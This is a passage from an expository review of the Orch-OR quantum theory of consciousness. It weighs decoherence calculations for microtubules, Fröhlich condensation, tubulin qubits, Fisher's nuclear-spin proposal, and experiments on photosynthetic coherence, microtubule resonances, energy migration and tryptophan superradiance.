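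Hameroff and Penrose suggest that the state spreads through gap junctions, protein channels that connect the interiors of neighbouring cells. Unlike a chemical synapse, an open gap junction lets electric current and small molecules pass directly between cells. Neurons joined in this way can synchronise their activity, and studies since 1998 have linked gap junctions between dendrites to the gamma rhythm. Hameroff builds on this in his "conscious pilot" model, in which the opening and closing of gap junctions moves a synchronised zone around the brain, and consciousness moves with it.

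The link to the gamma rhythm is not evidence of entanglement, because an ordinary electric current can synchronise cells. A gap junction's channel is also only one to two nanometres wide, far too narrow for a microtubule or even a single tubulin. Something smaller would have to carry the quantum state across without losing it to the surrounding water and ions. Hameroff and Penrose propose tunnelling and entanglement, both of which they list as untested, but do not identify a carrier. They also concede that nobody has found gap junctions between neurons and glia, the supporting cells that their 1998 predictions included in the network. They suggest that separate microtubules might instead become entangled without gap junctions, and again cite preliminary evidence from Bandyopadhyay.

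### Recent versions

Hameroff's more recent descriptions put less weight on any single frequency. He now describes vibrations that start among the aromatic rings at around 10¹² cycles per second and resonate through progressively slower ranges, down to the rhythms of the whole brain. OMCAN's *Neuroscience needs a revolution* calls the result a "quantum orchestra", in which collapses at different frequencies interfere with one another. Neither account includes a new calculation of E_G. The theory now includes so many frequencies that some part of it will match almost any rhythm experimenters find, so a match is weak evidence for it.

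A 2025 paper by An and Choi, cited in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026), models the helical paths as a surface code, a method of protecting quantum information from errors. These are the paths of the A-lattice, so the model's relevance to the brain depends on the same disputed structure.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes the theory much as it stood in 2014, with entangled tubulins across many neurons and a non-computable collapse. It notes that the theory does not explicitly explain how a person deliberates. The paper argues that an agent has to copy its model of the world, but quantum theory forbids copying an unknown quantum state. This argument would refute Orch-OR if the theory treats the agent as purely quantum. The paper suggests a hybrid in which consciousness is quantum and agency is classical. Orch-OR already alternates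 between quantum and classical phases, so it could probably adopt a similar division. But Hameroff and Penrose place the computation leading to a choice in the quantum phase, so they would have to move at least part of it to the classical phase.

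## Could a superposition in microtubules last long enough in a warm brain?

Orch-OR requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins to share a superposition for 25 milliseconds, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ of them to share one for 10⁻⁸ seconds in the version with beats. During that time, the alternatives must not leave different traces in their surroundings. But water and charged particles surround every microtubule and respond to its electric field. In 1999 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues reworked the calculation and got up to a tenth of a second. The two results differ by up to a factor of a trillion, mostly because of a few different assumptions about what moves, how far it moves and how close the nearest ion is.

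### How an ion ends a superposition

Suppose that a charge q is in a superposition of two places a small distance s apart, and that an ion of mass m with the same charge floats a distance a away. The charge pushes the ion with a force of gq²/a², where g is the Coulomb constant, which sets the strength of electric forces. This force differs between the two alternatives by roughly gq²s/a³, so after a time t the ion's momentum differs by about gq²st/a³. Heat already makes the ion's momentum uncertain by about √(mkT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Once the difference is as large as this uncertainty, the ion's motion reveals where the charge is, and the interference disappears. N charges that move together push N times as hard, so the superposition lasts for about

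τ ~ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Tegmark derives this formula by averaging over the ion's possible positions. He assumes the ion's position is as definite as the uncertainty principle allows, to within about 0.01 nanometres. A less definite position would shorten the time.

Tegmark applied the formula to an existing model of microtubules in which the tubulins' electric dipoles point one way along part of the tube and the opposite way along the rest. The boundary, called a kink, can travel along the tube. It carries a net charge of about 940 electron charges, because the model has 18 doubly charged calcium ions on each of the tube's 13 columns and the polarisation reverses at the kink. He calculated how long a kink could stay in a superposition of two positions 24 nanometres apart, with the nearest ion 26 nanometres away. For a sodium ion at body temperature, √(mkT) is 1.3 × 10⁻²³ kilogram metres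 per second. With 1,000 charges, the formula gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, or roughly 10⁻¹³. He left out about 1,000 other ions that are only slightly further away.

His figure of 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing is based on how often its sodium ions collide with other particles. Each of the million ions involved has a collision about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A single collision is enough to destroy the superposition because it reveals whether the ion is inside or outside the cell, so with a million ions the superposition lasts a millionth as long. Hameroff and his colleagues accept that such superpositions are unlikely, and Orch-OR does not depend on them.

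A system can decohere without losing much energy, so a microtubule could vibrate for a long time and still lose any superposition almost at once. In Tegmark's example, one collision with a water molecule hardly changes a grain's motion, but the molecule's new path shows where the grain was. He suspects that people who expect well-isolated quantum states in the brain have overlooked the difference between decoherence and energy loss.

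### Changing the inputs

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński object that Tegmark refuted a model nobody had proposed. They are right that Orch-OR does not put a kink in two places at once. They also question, with some justification, the charge Tegmark assigned to the kink. Their figures for tubulin's dipole imply a charge about 23 times the electron's, which would lengthen Tegmark's decoherence time to around 2 × 10⁻¹² seconds.

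They then adapt his formula to Orch-OR by replacing the charge with a dipole, a pair of opposite charges whose field fades faster with distance:

τ ~ ε a⁴√(mkT) / (3 g q p s)

Here p is the strength of the dipole, and ε is the dielectric constant, which measures how much the surrounding material weakens electric forces. The table applies their changes one at a time, using a separation of 2.5 femtometres and the most favourable round value for the angles.

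| Inputs | Lifetime (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Tegmark's values | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Separation of 2.5 femtometres instead of 24 nanometres | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Dipole instead of 1,000 charges, with the nearest ion 14 nanometres away | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dielectric constant of 10 instead of 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Hagan and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds for the last row, which a slightly larger separation and less favourable angles would reproduce.

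Most of the increase comes from the separation. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, put Tegmark's distances back into the dipole formula and got only 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. The 2.5 femtometres is how far the atomic nuclei move in Orch-OR. That distance matters for E_G, which depends on mass, but an ion outside the protein responds to electric charge. In the 2014 version of the theory, the nuclei move because an electron has shifted by about a nanometre, which is 400,000 times as far. For one electron shifting that far, with the ion 14 nanometres away and a dielectric constant of 10, Tegmark's formula gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ seconds. The 1990s version has the same problem, because the protein itself moved by 0.2 nanometres.

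The change from a charge to a dipole also reduces how much material is in superposition. The formula sets p at 337 debye (a unit of dipole strength), the calculated dipole of a single tubulin along the tube, and has no factor for the number of tubulins. At 14 nanometres, one such dipole disturbs an ion about as much as 1.5 electron charges would, whereas Tegmark used 1,000 charges. The calculation that gave the 337-debye dipole also gives tubulin a net charge of −10, even without its highly charged tail. Hagan and colleagues leave out this charge because oppositely charged ions gather round the protein and screen it. However, those ions are within about a nanometre of the protein's surface, close enough for its movements to affect them.

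The distance of 14 nanometres is also questionable. It runs from the centre of the microtubule to an ion just outside, which made sense for a kink that spans the whole tube. But a single tubulin is in the wall, with fluid a few nanometres away on both sides. Since the lifetime depends on the fourth power of this distance, halving the distance makes the lifetime 16 times shorter.

A dielectric constant of 10 is modest, since water's can be as high as 80. But water weakens electric forces because its molecules turn in response to a field. If the two states of a tubulin have different fields, the molecules turn slightly differently for each, so their orientations carry information about the state. Hagan and colleagues include the screening but not the extra decoherence this causes.

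They also point out that the formula assumes that nothing moves much before the superposition is gone, and that a lifetime of 10⁻⁴ seconds violates this assumption. Tegmark estimates that a kink crosses a short microtubule in 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds. They present the violation as a flaw in his derivation, but it arises only with their result, because his is short enough to satisfy the assumption. Over 10⁻⁴ seconds, many different ions would drift past each tubulin. Some of their effects would average out, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much.

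### From one tubulin to twenty billion

None of these papers calculates how long the whole superposition in Orch-OR would last. The estimate below is not a published result, only arithmetic based on their formulas. It assumes that:

- every participating tubulin has a different position in the two alternatives, as it must to contribute to E_G in the usual count
- each tubulin has its own nearest ion
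- the ions stay where they are
- nothing corrects errors.

In Tegmark's derivation, an ion multiplies the interference term by exp[−½(t/τ₁)²], where τ₁ is the lifetime for one tubulin. With N tubulins, the factors multiply to give

exp[−(N/2)(t/τ₁)²]

so the whole superposition lasts only τ₁/√N. For 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, √N is about 140,000.

| Basis for one tubulin's lifetime | One tubulin | 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins (0.025 seconds needed) | 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins (10⁻⁸ seconds needed) |
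|---|---|---|---|
| Hagan and colleagues, highest value with shielding | 10⁻¹ s | 7 × 10⁻⁷ s | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ s |
| Hagan and colleagues, highest value without shielding | 10⁻⁴ s | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ s | 4 × 10⁻¹³ s |
| One electron shifts by a nanometre | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ s | 10⁻¹⁴ s | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ s |

Even with the most favourable value, the lifetime is about 35,000 times too short for the 25-millisecond version and about 20 times too short for the version with beats. Tegmark divided by N rather than √N because all the charges in his kink push on the same ion. The lifetimes are even shorter wherever neighbouring tubulins push on the same ion.

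Adding tubulins to a superposition would speed up gravitational collapse more than decoherence, because the time to collapse falls as 1/N, where N is the number of tubulins, while the time to decoherence falls only as 1/√N. A large enough superposition would therefore collapse before it decohered. If one tubulin's superposition lasts 10⁻⁴ seconds before decohering, this would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ tubulins, 250,000 times as many as the brain contains. If it lasts a tenth of a second, this would take a quarter of the brain's tubulin.

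### Gel, ordered water and a supply of energy

The longest lifetimes depend on shielding. Hagan and colleagues propose that actin, another structural protein, forms a gel around bundles of microtubules during the quantum phase and turns liquid again for the classical phase. The gel and the microtubules would order the water between them, protecting a zone hundreds of nanometres wide. Hagan and colleagues say that increasing *a* tenfold raises the lifetime to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. Their *a*⁴ formula gives a 10,000-fold increase, not 1,000-fold, so they understate the benefit.

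However, they have little evidence for such a zone. They cite neutron measurements showing several layers of ordered water on surfaces inside cells, and several more that are partly ordered. A water molecule is about 0.3 nanometres across, so ten layers would be only 3 nanometres thick. A gel is also mostly water, and small ions can move through it.

Tegmark left collisions with water out of his microtubule estimate because other researchers had argued that the water might be part of the quantum system, but even ordered water molecules have thermal motion. If a tubulin's whole surface is in two places 2.5 femtometres apart and ordinary water molecules hit it about 3 × 10¹⁴ times a second, Tegmark's collision formula gives a lifetime of around 10⁻⁶ seconds for one tubulin. This treatment of a liquid is crude, but it suggests that even femtometre separations need protection from water. Collisions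 with different tubulins also add up in direct proportion to N, not √N.

Hameroff and Penrose now put the quantum states inside tubulin, in regions that repel water. This keeps water molecules and ions a small distance away but does not block their electric fields. In 2014 they described their earlier predictions about actin gel as moot, because they believed that Anirban Bandyopadhyay's experiments had found coherence in warm microtubules without the gel. The case for long-lived superpositions depends on those experiments, which the next section examines.

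Another suggestion is that a steady supply of energy protects the superposition, just as it keeps a laser working at room temperature. In microtubules, the energy would come from GTP, a molecule that releases energy when it splits. But the light waves in a laser are coherent in the sense that they keep in step, which classical waves can also do. A laser does not protect a superposition of two distinguishable patterns. Hameroff and Penrose's comparison with superconductors has a similar weakness. Vast numbers of electrons in a superconductor share one quantum state, but they do not have to be in two different arrangements at once.

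Hagan and colleagues also suggest that the helical paths around a microtubule could carry a quantum error-correcting code. Hameroff claimed in a debate that this would provide "an indefinite extension". Wiseman and Eisert quote him and reply that his claim ignores the threshold for error correction, about one error in 1,000 operations. In some early microtubule models, a tubulin switches in 10⁻⁹ seconds. If its superposition lasted 10⁻⁴ seconds, errors could stay below that threshold. If it lasted only 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ seconds, about a fifth of the interference would disappear during each operation, and the error rate would be far above the threshold.

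Error correction would also conflict with Penrose's rule. An error-correcting code hides information by making the stored alternatives look the same in any small group of parts, so interactions with the surroundings don't reveal which one is stored. Each tubulin would then have the same average position whether the code stored "vase" or "faces". The two mass distributions would be equal and E_G would be zero, so gravity could not select between them. At most, gravity would add errors for the code to correct.

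### Temperature, and contact with neurons

In Tegmark's formula, a superposition's lifetime is proportional to the square root of the temperature, so colder surroundings should destroy superpositions faster. Yet experimenters cool quantum devices to make superpositions last longer. Hagan and colleagues conclude that the theory behind the formula is flawed.

This dependence arises because a colder ion has a less uncertain momentum, so even a weaker push changes it detectably. Rosa and Faber show that the formula applies only while the uncertainty in the ion's position is small compared with its distance from the superposition. Below a certain temperature, about 0.0001 degrees above absolute zero for an ion 14 nanometres away, a different formula applies and the lifetime grows as the temperature falls. At body temperature the distance is more than 1,000 times the minimum uncertainty, so the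 condition is easily met. Hagan and colleagues are right that the formula can't be extended to absolute zero, but that doesn't make it wrong for a brain. Their own version also contains the factor √T, so the objection would apply equally to their longer lifetimes.

Tegmark also has an argument against all quantum theories of consciousness. Even if some part of the brain could stay coherent for a long time, he writes, "everything decoheres" as soon as that part communicates with neurons to create conscious experience.

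This does not follow if the communication comes afterwards. An ordinary computer can read the result of a quantum computation without spoiling it once the computation has finished. Orch-OR similarly alternates isolated quantum phases with classical ones, and it identifies the conscious moment with the collapse itself. Tegmark's argument is stronger against theories in which experience depends on continuous exchange between a quantum system and neurons.

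Orch-OR requires the microtubules to become isolated and then open to their surroundings again about 40 times a second. The isolated phase comes while the neuron is combining its inputs, when ions are flowing across nearby membranes and changing the voltage. If the motion of even a few ions depended on the state of the tubulins, the superposition would be lost, whether or not the neuron used the information.

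### Fröhlich condensation

In 1968 the physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed a way for living matter to organise vibrations despite the heat around it. A set of vibrating electric dipoles receives a constant supply of energy and exchanges some of it with its surroundings. As *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* explains, this exchange favours the flow of energy towards lower frequencies. Above a certain rate of supply, the extra energy collects in the slowest vibration. The number of energy quanta in a vibration of frequency f then follows approximately

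n ∝ 1 / (exp[(hf − μ)/kT] − 1)

where h is Planck's constant and μ rises with the energy supply. As μ approaches hf for the slowest vibration, the number of quanta in that vibration grows without limit. The formula resembles the one for an ultracold Bose–Einstein condensate, which suggested that warm tissue might support something similar. Orch-OR relied on this process to keep tubulins coherent.

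The number of quanta in a vibration does not show whether it is in a superposition, or even whether it keeps a steady rhythm. At body temperature, an 8-megahertz vibration contains about 800,000 quanta of random heat with no extra energy. Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and three colleagues therefore analysed Fröhlich's equations in 2009 and modelled a microtubule as a single line of tubulins. They distinguished weak, strong and coherent forms of condensation. A news report, *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* (2009), describes their finding that no amount of mechanical energy can produce the coherent form. Terahertz radiation or a microwave reactor would be more likely to produce it.

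In a later comment, Reimers and colleagues write that Fröhlich proposed that his equations would show behaviour like that of a Bose–Einstein condensate, but that their own analysis found the condensate would be "extremely incoherent". For it to have even significant classical effects, parts of the system would have to be hotter than 500 kelvin (about 230 °C) while the rest was at room temperature.

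Hameroff and Penrose replied in 2014 that a microtubule is a tube, not a line. They cited an earlier simulation by Alexei Samsonovich and colleagues, who used a two-dimensional lattice and found that vibrations peaked in patterns matching the sites where other proteins attach to microtubules. Their objection to the model's geometry is reasonable, but a match between vibration patterns and attachment sites does not show that the vibrations are quantum coherent. Hameroff and Penrose added that Bandyopadhyay's measurements had superseded the simulations.

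The evidence for Fröhlich condensation in general has since improved. *Cellular effects of terahertz waves* mentions a first observation in a protein, and *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology*, from 2026, describes growing evidence from several proteins. *Probing the existence of non-thermal Terahertz radiation induced changes* is more cautious and calls the proposed non-thermal effects of terahertz radiation on biological matter "rather unexplored and controversial". If the observations are correct, Reimers and colleagues' claim that condensation is unobserved no longer holds. Their objection to Orch-OR would still stand, because a large molecule can vibrate with all its parts in step and still be entirely classical.

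### Can tubulin act as a switch?

McKemmish, Reimers and the same colleagues also compared Orch-OR's original account of tubulin with experiments on how microtubules assemble and change. The theory needed tubulin to switch quickly and reversibly between two shapes, so that the shapes could form a superposition. The researchers found that the only known mechanism for such a change was the splitting of GTP. Reimers and colleagues describe this as an irreversible chemical reaction, not the vibration that the theory required. An irreversible reaction releases energy into the surroundings, which leaves a record of the reaction.

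Their objection about energy and heat, which Hameroff and Penrose accepted, depends on how many tubulins switch. If splitting one GTP releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules and all 10²⁰ tubulins in the brain switched 40 times a second, they would use about 320 watts, or about 16 times the brain's total power use. The 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in one conscious moment would use less than a ten-millionth of a watt. The irreversibility is the more serious problem because it applies even to a single tubulin.

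The electric dipoles that replaced these changes of shape come from London forces, which arise when the electrons in one molecule briefly shift to one side and cause a matching shift in a neighbour. Reimers and colleagues replied that these dipoles are continual fluctuations, so they cannot serve as qubits, the units of a quantum computer, which need at least two well-defined states. They asked for an exact description of the qubit's states, a mechanism to entangle qubits, and a way to keep them coherent for long enough. They added that the quantum processes observed in moving electrons usually decohere within 10 femtoseconds to 30 picoseconds. The longest of these times is about 300 times too short even for the version with beats.

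Hameroff and Penrose defended their qubit in *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014). In the main 2014 account, the qubit is a helical path of many coupled dipoles that can point one way or the other as a group. Such a group could in principle have two stable states, even though a single London dipole does not. But the main account does not give the values needed to calculate how long a superposition would last, which are the energies of these states, the rate of switching between them and the strength of their coupling to the surrounding water.

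### Other calculations

Researchers sympathetic to quantum theories of the brain have also found fairly short lifetimes. Hagan and colleagues report that Nikolaos Mavromatos and Dimitri Nanopoulos calculated lifetimes of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ seconds for dipole states in microtubules, depending on the assumptions. Rosa and Faber estimate 10⁻⁹ seconds when the microtubule interacts with an ion and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds when it interacts with a dipole. They conclude that gravitational collapse would come far too late, and suggest that decoherence itself might end the quantum phase and produce consciousness. Their proposal would not require decoherence to be delayed until gravity acts, but it would give up Penrose's non-computable collapse.

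Naskar and Joarder (2023), in *Quantum decoherence in Microtubules*, treat tubulin as a two-state system and consider two kinds of surroundings. In the first, a large collection of vibrating particles at body temperature, the interference term decays exponentially at a rate proportional to C₀, an unknown constant that depends on how strongly tubulin interacts with the particles. They state the lifetime as 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ C₀ seconds. But a stronger interaction should shorten the lifetime, and their equation, with Planck's constant restored, gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵/C₀ seconds. For the lifetime to reach 25 milliseconds, C₀ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which would require tubulin to be almost completely isolated.

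In the second case, the surroundings consist of spins, the tiny magnetic moments of particles. Naskar and Joarder find that a superposition can survive if tubulin tunnels between its two states strongly enough to outweigh the disturbance. Much of the interference remains when the ratio of tunneling to disturbance is 6, but it vanishes when the ratio is 0.1. They do not establish which ratio applies to real tubulin. The surviving superposition also has a nearly definite energy, like "plus" in the ammonia molecule, whereas a quantum computation would need arbitrary superpositions to survive. The result covers only one tubulin.

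*Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* (2024) defends a different theory, in which the dipoles of water molecules form ordered quantum states. It criticises Tegmark for using the mass of a water molecule, dividing by the number of ions and ignoring the brain's energy supply. The first criticism may be fair for that theory, which concerns how water molecules rotate, but it does not affect calculations about tubulin. Dividing by the number of ions is correct for collisions, because a collision with any one of them can reveal the state. The paper also cites a report of excitations in microtubules that last 5 nanoseconds, which is five million times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

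### Fisher's nuclear spins

Matthew Fisher's 2015 proposal avoids most of these problems by using the spin of phosphorus nuclei, which ions and water barely affect. This spin makes each nucleus a very weak magnet. Electric fields cannot turn the spin because the nucleus has no electric quadrupole moment, the kind of uneven charge that such fields could act on. Magnetic fields can turn it, but those from neighbouring nuclei are weak and mostly average out as molecules tumble in a liquid.

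In Fisher's account, an enzyme splits pyrophosphate, a molecule with two phosphorus atoms, into two phosphate ions whose nuclear spins are entangled. The phosphates combine with calcium into small clusters called Posner molecules, which may end up in different neurons. Whether two clusters bind would depend on their spins. Bound clusters would then break up and release calcium, which would trigger the release of neurotransmitter.

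The spins would have to stay entangled for hours. In 2018 Thomas Player and Peter Hore calculated an upper limit of 37 minutes under ideal conditions and expected the real time to be much shorter. In 2023 Shivang Agarwal and colleagues published simulations in which entanglement lasted less than a second in Posner molecules but hundreds of seconds in smaller calcium phosphate clusters. These times are still far longer than any calculated for tubulin's electric states.

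Hameroff and Penrose also list nuclear spins among the possible qubits for Orch-OR, but Reimers and colleagues point out that they do not identify the nuclei or explain how spins in microtubules would store information. Flipping a spin also adds almost nothing to E_G. Fisher's proposal does not need gravitational collapse, so evidence for the proposal would not support Orch-OR. The proposal's main difficulty is that a spin so well isolated from its surroundings has very little influence on them, yet it must affect whether two molecules bind.

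## What have experiments found about quantum effects in microtubules and other warm living matter?

Nobody has directly measured how long a superposition lasts in a microtubule, although doing so would settle much of the argument over decoherence. Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, is sympathetic to Orch-OR but lists the decoherence time of an intact microtubule as unknown. Scholes and Fleming (2026), in *What is quantum biology?*, write that the proposed role of microtubules in consciousness "awaits experimental verification". Experimenters have instead measured electrical resonances in microtubules, the movement of energy through them and the light they emit.

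Some quantum effects in warm living matter are well established. Scholes and Fleming give the example of enzymes that move hydrogen. Some work much faster with ordinary hydrogen than with its heavier form, deuterium, which suggests that the hydrogen tunnels. But one particle can tunnel without a lasting superposition of many molecules, so defenders of Orch-OR more often cite photosynthesis, which for a time seemed to offer a closer precedent.

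### Photosynthesis as a precedent

analytica-world's *Discovery of quantum vibrations in 'microtubules' corroborates theory of consciousness*, an announcement of Hameroff and Penrose's 2014 review, puts photosynthesis first in its list of examples of warm quantum coherence. Plants, algae and some bacteria have proteins that hold pigment molecules close together. When a pigment absorbs light, the energy passes from one pigment to another until it reaches a reaction centre, where it drives chemical reactions. In the classical account, it hops at random.

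In 2007 Gregory Engel and colleagues proposed that the energy moves as a wave, after studying the Fenna–Matthews–Olson (FMO) complex, a pigment protein from a green sulphur bacterium, at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). According to *Optimal Energy Transfer in Light-Harvesting Systems*, they claimed direct evidence of long-lived coherence between the excited electronic states of several pigments, and argued that this coherence lets the energy sample many routes and find the most efficient one. Another team then reported coherence lasting at least 300 femtoseconds at 277 kelvin (4 °C).

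Both teams used a series of very short laser pulses. If the early pulses put the complex into a superposition of two excited states, the signal from a later pulse oscillates as the delay between them increases, at a frequency set by the energy difference between the two states. These beats last as long as the superposition stays coherent. But the pulses can also make the atoms in a pigment vibrate, which produces similar beats.

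Most researchers now attribute the long-lived beats to vibrations. In a 2020 review, *Quantum biology revisited*, Jianshu Cao and colleagues concluded that coherence between electronic states is too brief to have a function in photosynthetic energy transfer. *Quantum coherent energy transport in the Fenna–Matthews–Olson complex at low temperature* found that electronic coherence could in principle sustain the transfer at 20 kelvin but is irrelevant at the temperatures of living cells.

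Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum coherent dynamics in allophycocyanin trimer complex*, tested another light-harvesting protein, from cyanobacteria. At room temperature, electronic coherence lasted about 20 femtoseconds, while energy took about 344 femtoseconds to move between pigments. If the coherence decays exponentially, only about 3 parts in 100 million would remain after 344 femtoseconds. Other beats lasted nearly 300 femtoseconds. Cooling the protein to 10 kelvin barely changed how long they lasted, and similar beats appeared in its isolated subunits, so Chen and colleagues attribute them to vibrations. An earlier study, *Quantum phase synchronization via exciton-vibrational energy dissipation sustains long-lived coherence*, had explained long-lived beats as a mixture of electronic excitation and vibration.

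Lorenzoni, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full microscopic simulations uncover persistent quantum effects in primary photosynthesis* that an influential study of FMO at room temperature underestimated how long electronic coherence lasts because its model of the noise was too simple. Scholes and Fleming take a middle position, that coherence contributes subtly to energy transfer but does not greatly speed it up.

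The original claims about photosynthesis would lend little support to Orch-OR even if they were right. A coherence time of 300 femtoseconds is more than 30,000 times too short for the version of the theory with beats, and the coherence involves only a few pigments in one protein. Photosynthesis shows that warmth alone does not rule out brief coherence, but it does not show that billions of proteins could share a superposition.

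### Electrical resonances

The main experimental support that Hameroff and Penrose cited in 2014 came from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan. In *Atomic water channel controlling remarkable properties of a single brain microtubule*, Sahu, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) assembled microtubules from pig-brain tubulin, stabilised them with the drug paclitaxel and placed them on a solid surface. They attached gold electrodes to single microtubules and applied alternating voltages over a wide range of frequencies.

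The current passed much more easily at certain frequencies. The team used three different circuits and kept only the conductance peaks that appeared in all three. The eight main peaks were at 12, 20, 22, 30, 101, 113, 185 and 204 megahertz. They disappeared when the team removed the water from inside the microtubule. Sahu and colleagues also reported that a microtubule conducts about 1,000 times better than a single tubulin, but only with the water inside.

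Classical physics also predicts resonances. A radio circuit responds strongly at some frequencies because energy moves back and forth between its parts, and an elastic structure with electric charges on it can do the same. Sahu and colleagues themselves compare the microtubule to a vibrating string. At body temperature, heat alone would give oscillations this slow tens of thousands of quanta or more, so quantum behaviour would be hard to see. To demonstrate it, the team would have had to put an oscillation into a superposition and detect interference. They did not do this, and they give no coherence time.

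The measurements are also difficult. Each contact between electrode and microtubule had a resistance of about 300 million ohms, and the team describes checking thousands of real peaks and noise peaks one by one. Independent replication is therefore especially important, but Echternach notes that the electrical results come largely from this one group and have not yet been independently replicated. *Magneto-thermal vibrations of single brain extracted microtubule in its super-non-conducting state* makes stronger quantum claims, but it is also by Sahu, Ghosh and Bandyopadhyay.

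### Energy that travels further than expected

Each tubulin contains eight units of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it as fluorescence. Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far the absorbed energy travels (*Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, 2023). They also used pig-brain tubulin and paclitaxel, but kept the microtubules in solution at room temperature. They labelled some of the tubulins with a dye that takes energy from nearby tryptophans and so shortens their fluorescence. If energy can move between tryptophans, the dye also affects those further away.

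Kalra and colleagues measured how the fluorescence shortened as they added more dye, and calculated from this that the energy travels 6.6 nanometres, a little less than the length of a tubulin. They also simulated random hopping with Förster theory, the standard account of how energy jumps between molecules that are not in contact. In the simulation, the energy travelled only 1.5 nanometres, even when they included hops through tyrosine, another amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light.

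Several later papers treat the gap as a quantum effect. Gassab and colleagues say the distance exceeds classical predictions, and *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites the experiment as support for coherent energy transfer. But the 6.6-nanometre figure comes from a calculation that assumes diffusion, a random walk in which distance grows with the square root of time. The experiment measured how long fluorescence lasted and did not test whether the energy kept a definite phase as it moved.

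Kalra and colleagues suggest more modest explanations. Förster theory treats each molecule as a dipole, which is inaccurate when molecules are very close, and overlapping electron clouds could help energy move between them. They also suggest that several molecules might share an excitation, which would involve some coherence but not necessarily for long. The distance was already 4 nanometres in free tubulin, so much of the excess does not depend on the microtubule's lattice. They say their method is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

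The energy would also take only about 3.5 nanoseconds to cover 6.6 nanometres. This follows from the formula for a two-dimensional random walk, L² = 4Dt, where L is the distance, t the time and D the diffusion coefficient, which the team put at 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ square centimetres per second. Echternach mentions a coherence time of about 10⁻⁸ seconds, which comes from using Orch-OR to interpret the same distance. That matches the time required by the version of Orch-OR with beats, but calculating it depends on assuming Orch-OR, the theory it would be supporting.

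The anesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Kalra and colleagues think the drugs change how the protein screens electric forces between tryptophans, which would slow ordinary hopping too. Picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, also weakened the dye's effect on tryptophan, so this kind of change is not specific to drugs that remove consciousness.

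### Superradiance

Superradiance is the faster emission of light by a group of molecules that act together. Suppose that two identical molecules, A and B, are much closer together than the wavelength of the light they emit, and that they share one quantum of energy. The state is then

(A excited + B excited)/√2

If a single excited molecule has an amplitude *a* for emitting a photon, the two contributions add to (a + a)/√2 = √2 *a*. The emission rate is proportional to the square of the amplitude, 2*a*², so the pair emits at twice the rate of one molecule. With a minus sign between them, the contributions cancel and the pair emits nothing. In the ideal case, N molecules can emit N times as fast as one, and other combinations of the same molecules emit almost no light.

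Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues calculated how strong this effect could be in microtubules and larger structures in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024). In a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps organise cell division, the brightest state could emit light about 4,000 times as fast as a single tryptophan. They extrapolated to nearly 7,000 times for bundles of microtubules in axons. These figures assume that all the tryptophans have the same excitation energy. When the team added random variations in this energy about as large as the thermal energy at room temperature, the enhancement in a centriole fell from about 3,600 times to about 20.

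They could test only the smaller structures. They dissolved tryptophan, tubulin and microtubules in a buffer and measured the quantum yield, the number of photons emitted per photon absorbed. The table gives their results at two excitation wavelengths, corrected for light absorbed by other amino acids.

| Sample | Quantum yield at 280 nanometres | Quantum yield at 295 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1% | 11.4 ± 1.1% |
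| Tubulin | 10.6 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 1.3% |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1% | 14.7 ± 1.6% |

Assembly into microtubules thus raised the yield by 66 per cent at 280 nanometres and by 35 per cent at 295. Echternach reports a rise of 160 per cent, but that compares the corrected figure for microtubules with an uncorrected one for tubulin. The measurement at 295 nanometres is cleaner because almost only tryptophan absorbs light there. At that wavelength, the difference between tubulin and microtubules is less than twice the combined uncertainty.

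If the tryptophans emit independently, the yield should change only when their immediate surroundings change. Such a change could be enough to explain the result. Babcock and colleagues note that tryptophan's yield in different proteins ranges from about a tenth to nearly three times its value in water. They consider this explanation unlikely because the yield fell when tryptophan became part of tubulin, which suggests that the protein increases losses. But packing tubulins together could still reduce some of those losses.

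Measuring how long the fluorescence lasts would help show why the yield rises. If superradiance raises it by speeding up emission, the fluorescence should fade sooner. If less energy turns into heat, the fluorescence should last longer. Babcock and colleagues did not measure this, partly because the decay is too complicated to give a reliable emission rate. Sahu and colleagues had found the same decay times in tubulin and microtubules, from about 0.3 to 6 nanoseconds. Combined with the higher yield, these times would imply that microtubules emit somewhat faster, by less than a factor of two, but the two teams used different samples.

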